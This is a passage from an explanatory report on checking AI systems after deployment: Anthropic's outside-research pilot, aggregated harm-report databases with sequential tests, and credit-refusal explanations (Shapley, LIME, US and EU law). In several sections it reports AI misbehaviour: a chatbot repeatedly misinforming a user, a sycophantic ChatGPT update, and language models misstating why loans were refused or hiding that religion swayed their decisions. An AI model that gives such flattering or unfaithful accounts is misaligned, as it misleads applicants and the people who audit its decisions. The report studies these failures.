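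Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders choose what to study. In a 2026 pilot, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that in more than half, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic could review the studies for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block unwelcome findings.

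The researchers received only group descriptions and counts. They tried out their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic removed one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a question was badly worded. It also chose the partners, ran the analysis and withheld or edited less than 5% of the results in each study. The pilot was slow and expensive, and Anthropic has not decided how far to expand it.

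### Whether users learn that a fault affected them

Sheahan suggests using the faults that OpenAI finds to improve its rules, direct research and alert staff to serious problems, but she does not mention telling the users. The person who lost rows from a spreadsheet already knew about the fault. But another user, who had felt an earthquake and asked about it, was told several times that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby, and may still believe that.

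Users never see replayed answers, so no one needs to be notified about faults in them. The faults that OpenAI counts after release did reach people, but OpenAI removes account details before the analysis, which protects users' privacy but makes them harder to contact. Clio's research results have the same limitation. Its safety results can be traced to accounts, but in the cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe, Anthropic removed accounts that broke its rules rather than contacting people whom Claude had misled.

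A company could warn people without identifying anyone, for example by notifying all users of a feature that it gave wrong answers between certain dates. The user with the earthquake question would then at least know to check again.

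## Report databases: turning individual complaints into evidence about groups

Ana, whose rental application was rejected because of another woman's eviction, cannot tell from her own case whether she was unlucky or the model makes this mistake more often in her community. If 300 rejected applicants reported their cases to the same database, someone could count how many came from each community.

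AI companies can look for such patterns in their own records, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with conversations. Outsiders do not have those records, so they depend on people to submit reports.

### How the US collects reports about vaccines

The best-developed example is the US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which since 1990 has collected reports of health problems after vaccination. Patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers can send a report even if they are unsure the vaccine caused the problem. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration look for *signals*, meaning unusual patterns or unusually high numbers of reports. A signal may lead to a study using other medical data. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that most reported events turn out to be unrelated to the vaccine.

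Raw report counts can be misleading. The US health department's guide *what is VAERS and what does it do* describes a group that labelled certain vaccine batches toxic because they had the most reports. But a batch of 100,000 doses will normally produce more reports than a batch of 3,000. A fair comparison requires knowing how many people received each batch, and CDC usually doesn't know how many people have had a particular vaccine, though it did for Covid-19 vaccines.

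### Collecting reports about AI in the same way

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose similar databases for AI. In *aggregated individual reporting*, people report their experiences with one particular system, an administrator combines the reports as they arrive, and certain results lead to action. In one of their examples, a non-profit collects reports from a bank's loan applicants. If the reports show that the bank's algorithm refuses financially healthy Black applicants more often than others, the non-profit gathers evidence for a lawsuit.

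The administrator could also be the provider or a deployer, such as a hospital that collects staff reports about software it has bought. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

### From shares of reports to rates of harm

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. Suppose 10,000 people apply for flats and 2,000 of them (20%) belong to one ethnic group. If the database receives 200 reports of wrongful refusal and 70 of them (35%) come from that group, the ratio of the two shares is 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75.

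The same ratio can be found by dividing the group's reporting rate by the rate for all applicants. In the group, 70 of 2,000 people reported, or 3.5%. Among all applicants, 200 of 10,000 did, or 2%, and 3.5 ÷ 2 is again 1.75.

A group can report more often because it suffers more harm or because it sends more reports for the same amount of harm. The reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harmed person, so

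ratio of shares = relative risk × over-reporting.

*Relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. *Over-reporting* is the group's number of reports per harmed person divided by the average number. If over-reporting is at most *b*, then

relative risk ≥ ratio of shares ÷ *b*.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues give an example in which the true ratio is at least 1.75 and over-reporting is at most 1.25. The group's risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. In the housing example, this would fit wrongful refusals for 10% of all applicants (1,000 people) and 14% of the group (280 people).

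The database itself contains no information about *b*. Someone has to assume a value or estimate it from other evidence.

### Why checking after every report needs a higher threshold

A high ratio based on a few reports may be due to chance. Administrators could wait for a fixed number of reports and run one statistical test, but they want to learn of problems as soon as possible. If they run an ordinary test after every new report, they will raise too many false alarms, because each test is another chance to get a false positive. Similarly, someone who tests a fair coin for bias after every toss will eventually get a result that looks like bias.

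A *sequential test* allows for this. In the simplest version, the program counts the reports from each group and flags a group when its count exceeds

*t* × *β* × *p* + ½ × √[2.07 × *t* × ln(*k* × (2 + log₂ *t*)² ÷ *α*)].

Here *t* is the number of reports so far, *p* is the group's share of the population, *β* is the ratio that would cause concern, *k* is the number of groups, and *α* is the accepted chance of ever wrongly flagging any group. The first term is the number of reports expected from a group whose ratio is exactly *β*. The second is a safety margin that accounts for the repeated checks and the number of groups.

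Suppose the administrator is watching ten groups, including the one with 20% of applicants, has set *β* at 1.4, and accepts a 10% chance of a false flag. After 200 reports, the group has 70 and the threshold is 87, so the program does not flag it, although a single ordinary test of this group alone would have done so at about 65. If the pattern continues, the group will have 700 of the first 2,000 reports, and the program will flag it because the threshold will be about 660. The flag is evidence that the group's ratio is above 1.4, but not that it is as high as the observed 1.75. If the group over-reports by a factor of at most 1.25, its risk is at least 1.12 times the average.

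Another version uses imaginary bets. For each group, the program starts with one euro and bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are set so that the program makes no money on average if the group's true share is at or below the limit. In that case, it has at most a 1% chance of ever turning its euro into 100. To keep the chance of any false flag across ten groups to at most 10%, the program flags a group when its euro has become 100.

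### Heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination

Some Covid-19 vaccines occasionally cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran their tests on the VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order they arrived, to see when the tests would have raised an alarm. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and began by assuming that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports.

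All the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The betting test did so after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and the counting test after 69, on 28 March. A version of the counting test with a smaller, approximate safety margin would have flagged them after only 34 reports, on 22 February. These totals include reports from everyone, not just young men. At a factor of 3, the tests needed between 70 and 111 reports, and the slowest raised the alarm on 20 April.

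Unlike officials in early 2021, the researchers knew which side effect to look for, though they argue that doctors' case studies could have pointed to it at the time. According to the National Academies, reports from health workers did lead Israel's health ministry to begin monitoring myocarditis in February 2021, and the first American signal came from the military.

The researchers may also have had more reports than officials did. Their data contained 111 reports by 20 April, whereas *CDC Says It Has Seen No 'Signals' Linking COVID Vaccines and Myocarditis* (2021), a news report from 27 April, gives 45 since January. The two counts may use different definitions, or some reports may have entered the public files late. On 27 April, the CDC's director said that federal monitoring showed no signal after 200 million vaccinations.

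The pattern became public soon afterwards. On 17 May, a CDC working group concluded that the cases were mostly in adolescents and young adults and more often in males, according to ACPHD's *Cases of Myocarditis/Pericarditis after Receipt of mRNA Vaccines*, a county health notice. An alarm at factor 2 would have come seven to twelve weeks earlier, if the reports were available on the dates in the file.

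A more basic difficulty is that young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine. Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, estimated that 1.76 cases per million would normally occur each week among men aged 18 to 24, compared with 0.38 among women of the same age and 0.78 among men in their forties. Young men could therefore have had more than twice their share of reports even if the vaccine had been harmless.

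Comparing the reports with those expected rates gave stronger evidence. Men aged 18 to 24 had 52.4 reported cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine, about 30 times the expected number. A test based on shares can identify the group with the most harm without showing that the vaccine caused it.

Officials acted on the reports. According to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2020-2021*, a federal advisory committee met on 23 June and judged that the vaccines' benefits outweighed their risks for adolescents and young adults. People being vaccinated then received a fact sheet that included the risk of myocarditis.

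### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The second experiment is closer to algorithmic decisions. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup reported large racial gaps in American mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues tested whether complaints could have revealed these gaps. They used records of about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders, with 115 groups defined by sex, race and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income.

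The researchers used real refusals but had to invent the complaints. They tried three patterns of reporting, each in 100 random orders. The table shows the average results of the betting test. "True risk" is the relative risk of the group that the test flagged first.

| Who complains about a refusal | Highest over-reporting by any group | Reports needed at factor 1.2 | True risk | Reports needed at factor 1.8 | True risk |
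|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test found groups with a clearly higher risk even when most complaints came from people whose refusal did not count as harm. But raising the factor from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test up to 26 times slower. Dai, Gradu and colleagues recommend starting with a low factor and raising it later, which their method allows without extra false alarms.

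The mathematical guarantee was much weaker than these results suggest. Over-reporting reached 2.7 in the third pattern, so a flag at factor 1.8 guarantees only a relative risk of at least 1.8 ÷ 2.7, or 0.67, which a group with less harm than average could have. The approximate counting test came close to flagging such groups at factor 1.6 in the third pattern, where the groups it flagged first had an average true relative risk of only 1.05.

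A high relative risk also does not prove discrimination. A lender may refuse someone with a healthy level of debt for another reason, such as missed payments. Investigators can use the test to decide which group to look at, but they still have to compare individual files.

### Do groups report harm at similar rates?

Covid-19 vaccines offer a rare chance to check the assumption about over-reporting. *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States* (Asch, Luo and Chen, 2024) analysed 620,456 VAERS reports. For each additional 10% of a state's vote that went to the Republican candidate in 2020, the odds of a report after vaccination were 5% higher and the odds of a severe report were 25% higher. The study found no such link for flu vaccines, which suggests that attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines caused the difference, rather than a general habit of reporting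 more.

The data describe states, not individuals, and the conclusion assumes that the vaccines were equally safe everywhere. If the conclusion is right, a state whose Republican vote was 20 points above average would have about 1.56 times (1.25 × 1.25) the average rate of severe reports, which exceeds the limit of 1.25 in Dai, Gradu and colleagues' example. Publicity can also change reporting. The CDC notes that people who hear about side effects may report any illness that follows a vaccination.

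Under-reporting may be worse among the people a database is meant to help. They may not know that the database exists, may not speak its language, or may fear trouble with their landlord. If a group is harmed at twice the average rate but sends half as many reports per harmed person as average, its share of reports equals its share of the population, and the test would never flag the group.

AI adds a further difficulty because a refused applicant like Ana often cannot tell that the refusal was wrong, whereas a patient with myocarditis has a diagnosis. The quality of the reports therefore depends on the explanations people have received.

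An administrator can contact a random sample of applicants, including those who did not report, and ask what happened to them. This would give a rough estimate of over-reporting in each group. Such a survey costs more than waiting for reports, and the administrator needs a list of applicants, which an outside organisation may not have.

### False reports and campaigns

A doctor once reported to VAERS that a vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, to show that the system would accept such a claim. HHS notes that the report would still be in the database if he had not withdrawn it. A single false report does little damage, and VAERS staff ask for medical details for serious reports. Of the 1,991 myocarditis reports that Oster and colleagues examined, 1,626 met the official definition, 208 did not, and 157 lacked enough information.

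Coordinated reports are more dangerous because the sequential test accounts for chance variation but can't detect false reports. Suppose the group with 20% of applicants suffers average harm and has sent 400 of 2,000 reports. With the settings used earlier, about 375 invented reports attributed to that group would be enough to get it flagged. A company could also hide a real disparity by arranging for false reports attributed to other groups.

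Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge the risk and compare it with "review bombing", in which crowds flood a product with bad reviews. They suggest checking a subset of the reports. An administrator could also ask for proof, such as a refusal letter, but every demand will discourage some honest people from reporting.

### What doctors reported about AI note-taking

Even honest reports can give a distorted picture if a few people send most of them. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied software that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. At a large American hospital system, 470 doctors used one such product in 50,123 appointments and could comment on each note. Only 55 did, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467 comments.

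The researchers used software to group the comments by topic and removed 77 that did not concern safety. Of the rest, 18.5% were about medication, including wrong names and doses. Others described invented diagnoses or statements attributed to the wrong person. Another 17.2% concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. A test based on each topic's share of comments assumes that reports are independent, so it might have flagged sleep medicine as a problem area. Counting each person only once would reduce this effect.

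The comments show that these errors occurred in real appointments, but not how often. Fewer than 1% of appointments produced a comment, and a doctor who corrects a wrong dose may not bother to report it. In a separate survey covering several products, some doctors said the software reduced mistakes because they no longer had to type while listening. The study does not describe any change to the software or its use in response to the comments. None of the feedback came from patients, who might have noticed other errors.

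### Which channels lead to action?

Several other channels collect reports about AI or about companies' treatment of their customers. The table follows the comparison by Dai, Raji and colleagues.

| Channel | What it collects | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents involving any AI system, mostly from the news | The database publishes them |
| OECD's AI incident monitor | News stories from around the world | The monitor catalogues them |
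| Flaw disclosure and bug bounties | Faults that outsiders find in a system, sometimes for a reward | The provider usually deals with each fault separately |
| US consumer finance complaints | Customers' complaints about financial companies | The company has to respond to the customer |
| RegretsReporter | YouTube recommendations that viewers regretted | Mozilla published the pattern and YouTube responded publicly |
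| FairFare | Ride-hailing drivers' pay | Drivers used the results to organise, and the data influenced legislation |

The two incident collections show what kinds of things go wrong. One entry concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. But counting entries cannot show how often any system fails, because the collections cover many systems and contain mostly cases that journalists found newsworthy, so an incident like Ana's would probably never appear.

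Flaw disclosure works better for faults that one person can demonstrate, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal private data. The provider can reproduce and repair the fault without knowing how many people it has affected. Unequal treatment is harder to report this way because a single refusal rarely demonstrates it.

The consumer finance database gives individual customers the most, since they get a reply. Yet Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from combining its complaints, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. VAERS reports, by contrast, have led to research and safety warnings, but a report does not entitle the sender to a remedy.

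Combining reports does not guarantee action. Mozilla found that YouTube's algorithm was disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching, and that people who did not speak English were the worst affected. YouTube never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm as a result. After complaints on social media, OpenAI did withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but that fault was easy to demonstrate and funny enough to spread.

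A database's usefulness depends partly on who runs it. A provider can investigate a pattern and fix the system, but it can also keep the findings to itself. An independent organisation can publish its findings and put pressure on the provider, but it can't fix the system and may not last. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked drivers' pay, no longer exists, for example. Official bodies such as the CDC are more likely to last, and a law can require companies to report serious incidents, as the EU AI Act does in some cases.

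## A refused loan: how the reasons are computed and given

Someone who wants to report or contest a wrong refusal first needs to know what counted against her. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and their methods show how much an explanation depends on choices about how to compute it.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 450:

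score = 500 + 10 × years of credit history − 2 × percentage of credit limit used + monthly income in hundreds of euros.

Lena has three years of credit history, uses 70% of her credit limit and earns €3,000 a month. Her score is 500 + 30 − 140 + 30 = 420, so the bank refuses her. (Lena, the bank and the formula are invented.)

To say which feature was responsible, the bank has to compare her with someone else. The table shows two possible comparisons.

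| | Lena | Average applicant | Contribution | Average existing customer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | 3 | 8 | −50 | 10 | −70 |
| Credit limit used | 70% | 40% | −60 | 50% | −40 |
| Monthly income | €3,000 | €3,200 | −2 | €3,000 | 0 |
| Score | 420 | 532 | −112 | 530 | −110 |

Each contribution is the feature's weight in the formula multiplied by the difference between Lena's value for that feature and the comparison group's average. When Lena is compared with the average applicant, her credit use lowers her score the most. When she is compared with the bank's existing customers, who have longer histories and use more of their limits, her short history lowers it the most. Both results are correct because each explains the gap between her score and a different group's average score.

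### Shapley values

Subtraction is enough here because the formula only adds up separate effects. In many newer credit models, the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the bank takes another 30 points from anyone who has less than five years of history and uses more than 60% of the limit. Lena's score would then fall to 390, and neither feature alone would account for the extra 30-point loss.

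*Shapley values*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide such joint effects among the features. The bank starts with the average applicant's data, replaces them with Lena's one feature at a time, and notes how the score changes. If history comes first, it lowers the score by 50 points, and credit use then lowers it by 90 because it triggers the penalty. If credit use comes first, it lowers the score by 60 and history lowers it by 80. Averaging over all possible orders gives −65 for history, −75 for credit use and −2 for income, which together account for the whole 142-point gap.

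In general, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features that have Lena's values, and |*S*| is the size of that set. The score *v*(*S*) uses Lena's values for the features in *S* and the average applicant's values for the rest, so the last bracket is the change in score when feature *j* also takes Lena's value. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*, and Σ means adding the results for every possible *S*.

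Three features give only 8 combinations to score, but 30 features give more than a billion. SHAP, the most common software for this, therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations, or uses a shortcut for models built from decision trees.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains Lena's score without a comparison group. It generates many artificial applicants who resemble her, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, counting the applicants closest to her more heavily. Applied to the bank's original formula, it would recover the weights: 10 points per year of history, −2 per percentage point of credit use and 1 per €100 of income.

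LIME's weights show what small changes to the applicant's features would do to the score, whereas Shapley values divide up the gap between that score and a baseline. The two can disagree even when both methods work properly. For example, if all of LIME's artificial applicants have under five years of credit history and use over 60% of their limits, they all get the 30-point penalty. LIME would then treat the penalty as a constant and attribute none of it to either feature, while the Shapley method splits it between them.

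A counterfactual explanation is easier to read. With the original formula, the bank would have approved Lena if she had used 55% of her limit instead of 70%. It would also have approved her with six years of history, with an income of €6,000, or with four years of history and 60% credit use. Calling one of these the "nearest" means deciding how many percentage points of credit use equal a year of history. The counterfactual also shows something the contributions don't. Lena's credit use lowered her score by 60 points compared with the average applicant, but she needed only 30 of those points back to be approved.

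### From contributions to a letter

In US law, a refusal of credit is an *adverse action*, and the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, impose this duty. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If it does not give the reasons, she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer, according to the rule as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The lender cannot simply state that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

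Lenders usually keep a list of standard reasons, each with a code and a short phrase. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a way to choose from such a list. The lender groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, calculates each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved applicant, and reports the factors with the largest values. Lena's letter might give "proportion of credit limit used" and "length of credit history" as the reasons.

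The letter can be that brief under *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, but the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the letter need not mention the 70%, the 55% or the pass mark of 450.

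The commentary also describes two acceptable comparisons. The lender can compare the applicant with everyone who applied, or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose applicants who just passed average five years of history, 62% credit use and an income of €3,200, which gives a score of 458. Compared with them, Lena's contributions are −20 for history, −16 for credit use and −2 for income, so history lowers her score most. Compared with all applicants, credit use lowers it most. Her letter would probably name both factors either way. The choice matters more when a model has dozens of features and the letter lists at most four.

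Even a careful ranking of reasons can leave out the one most worth checking. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short history and high credit use add 4 units of risk, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 units each to short history and high credit use, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. If the credit-use figure was wrong, correcting it alone would remove all 4 units, but the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. This is a weakness because one purpose of the notices is to help people find errors. The other is to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds.

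### Which American guidance still applies

In May 2022 the CFPB confirmed in a circular that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). In a second circular, in 2023, it addressed lenders that tick a stock reason on its sample form even though the reason doesn't fit the case. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

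The duty still applies after the withdrawal. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the act and the official commentary on reasons are unchanged. A 2026 rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its results, but left the notification requirements in place. A lender with a complex model must therefore still give Lena accurate reasons, although no current CFPB circular applies that duty to algorithms.

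### How often the methods disagree

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the comparison group affects the leading reason for a refusal. They simulated credit records, trained a model on them and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 people chosen at random from those who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 from the same pool whom the model treated most like the applicant. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, changed it for only about 7%.

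One applicant had a seriously late payment and used 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, the late payment was by far the largest reason for the refusal, and credit use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the more similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so credit use became the largest reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was extreme. The 32% figure covers only the first reason, and a letter with four reasons would change less often.

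Changing the method can also matter. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP and LIME to a model trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods' overall rankings shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. LIME's results also vary from one run to the next because it generates its artificial applicants at random. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs.

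That study also tested the effect of sorting one numerical feature into bands, as a lender might do with age, without changing the model. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the setting, the SHAP values changed a lot while the decision stayed the same. But the ranking of features hardly changed, so a letter that names only the top reasons would usually have stayed the same.

*XALIGN* (2026) found some agreement when it compared two versions of SHAP with LIME on 1,000 German credit applicants. All three methods showed that longer and larger loans tended to push the prediction towards bad credit risk, though they differed on where the effect was strongest. The methods seem more reliable for identifying which features matter than for ranking them.

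No single test can determine which explanation is most faithful to the model. One kind of test removes the features named in the explanation and checks whether the score improves, while another keeps only those features and checks whether the score stays bad. Suppose a penalty applies to anyone with a short history *or* high credit use, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the short history fails the first test, because high credit use still triggers the penalty, but passes the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test depends on what the explanation is for, so whoever chooses the test should justify the choice.

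### Choosing a convenient explanation

A lender can exploit this freedom to give the reason it prefers. If Lena's bank thinks she might dispute its figure for her credit use, it can compare her with existing customers and put her short history first. Every number in the calculation would still be true. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that providers can select explanations that are hard to contest. A simple safeguard is to fix the comparison group before anyone applies and record it where an inspector can see it.

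An adversary can also fool both SHAP and LIME by exploiting the artificial records they use, according to research cited by Pratama and Tseng. Some of these records describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. A dishonest lender could write software that recognises such records and scores them by a harmless rule, while scoring real applicants by a discriminatory one. The explanations would then describe the harmless rule. An inspector could still detect the discrimination by comparing results for real applicants, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

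### The Austrian customer whose explanation contradicted her refusal

European law requires more than a list of factors. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

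A mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she was not creditworthy according to an automated assessment by the credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how it had reached this result, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, which didn't match the refusal, so CK could see that something was wrong.

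The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, and the agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already disclosed enough. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the second court wanted the agency to hand over her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

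In February 2025 the EU Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse for failing to explain. It also had to explain why the result behind the refusal differed from the one it had given her.

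The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the bank could tell Lena that it would have approved her loan at 55% credit use. This would not show whether the recorded 70% was correct, but the GDPR gives her a separate right to see her data and check it.

The Court held that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

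The ruling does not prescribe SHAP, LIME or any comparison group, so lenders keep much of the freedom described above. More than five years after CK had won in the first court, her case went back to Vienna for a decision on exactly what the agency had to give her.

### Do people understand the reasons?

An explanation can be legally adequate but still useless to the applicant. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, note that a loan applicant cannot be expected to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means. They cite research in which both lay people and experts preferred short written accounts to the raw values and found them easier to understand. Pratama and Tseng cite similar findings, but warn that fluent text may persuade people even when it is wrong.

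Liking an explanation is weak evidence of understanding it. A stricter test is to ask readers to predict the model's decisions from it. For example, researchers could show people Lena's letter and ask whether the bank would approve her at 60% credit use. The two standard reasons don't contain enough information to answer, but someone who knew that the limit was 55% could correctly say that the bank would refuse her.

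### When a language model writes the letter

Because people prefer written accounts, developers now give the computed contributions to a language model, which writes the explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five models on 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, promotions, schoolwork and law school admission. Each model received the person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values. A different model then extracted the claims from each explanation, and the researchers compared those claims with the input. In a hand check of 100 explanations, the extraction was fully correct for 94.

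| Model | Feature values correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

"Direction" means whether a feature counted for or against the person. In 86% of the direction errors, the model presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. These errors usually sounded sensible. In the German credit data, for instance, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly.

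Such errors can affect groups unequally. In the German data, GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the most important factor even when it was not. The checking account was the most important factor for 57% of men and 38% of women, and the model identified the main reason correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. The two most accurate models showed no such group differences. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given applicants' race in the law school data, its texts for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants included an assurance that race or gender had played no part, which left less room for other information about the applicant.

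Pratama and Tseng examined one letter, written by a much smaller model, explaining why an applicant for a $92,000 loan had a 94% predicted risk of default. The letter attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, although all three had lowered it. It omitted the size of the loan, which had raised the predicted risk most. One case can't show how often such errors occur, but these would have been easy to catch. Pratama and Tseng propose that software check whether each feature named in a letter was among those supplied, whether the letter correctly states if that feature raised or lowered the risk, and whether the most important feature appears. If a letter fails, the lender can send a standard text instead.

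A letter can pass all these checks and still mislead. In the same data, an earlier default ranked only 16th of 17 features, because the lender's own loan grade already took it into account. An applicant told that her "loan grade" was the problem gets an accurate description of the model but does not learn that the old default affected the grade, so she would have no reason to check whether the default was really hers.

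A true reason may also be only one of several. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) used 20 language models to explain refusals under fixed rules, including those for American public housing. In one case, a family was refused because it had too much money and owned a suitable home, and either was enough for a refusal. The model's explanation included only the money, so the family could have reduced its savings, applied again and been refused again. Where several rules might apply, explanations from the newest commercial models included enough of them in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% for the weakest model. Credit scores work differently, because extra points for one feature can make up for another. But a bank that also rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy could mislead an applicant in the same way.

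### When a language model makes the decision

If a language model decides on the loan, there may be no table of contributions to check its reasons against. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models' written reasons matched what had influenced their decisions. They created pairs of loan applications that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion, and compared the models' decisions.

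Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In the pairs where the decision changed, it cited religion as a factor only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, it called the applicant's debt too high in the refusal, which would have seemed reasonable to anyone who read only that decision. In the approval, it wrote that good credit outweighed the same debt.

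The applications were synthetic, the effect was small, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a bank that uses a language model this way cannot simply copy the model's stated reasons into its letters. It has to change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes, and this will reveal only influences that a person or another model has proposed testing.

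## A refused loan: what an applicant needs to get the decision changed

Lena's bank refused her loan because she scored 420 and needed 450. Suppose its letter adds that it would have approved her if she had used 55% of her credit limit instead of 70%. She can take this as advice. She owes €3,500 on a card with a recorded limit of €5,000, so paying off €750 would bring her to 55%, and a new application would succeed. Changing her circumstances in this way to get a different decision is called recourse.

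But suppose the card company raised her limit to €7,000 last year, and the bank's file still shows the old one. She really uses 50% of her limit, which gives a score of 460, so the bank should have approved her without any repayment. If she asks the bank to correct the file and reverse the refusal, she is contesting the decision.

Researchers have studied recourse much more than contestation. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) suggest that this is partly because there is no clear definition of when a decision is contestable, and partly because companies have little incentive to give people evidence to use against them.

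### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision *normatively incorrect* because it conflicts with the bank's own principle.

The bank cannot see the future, so it relies on data. Suppose it lends to anyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying. A refusal is wrong given the person's data, or *epistemically incorrect*, if more than 90% of people with the same data would repay. In symbols, the correct decision given the data *x* is to approve exactly when

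P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*) > *τ*,

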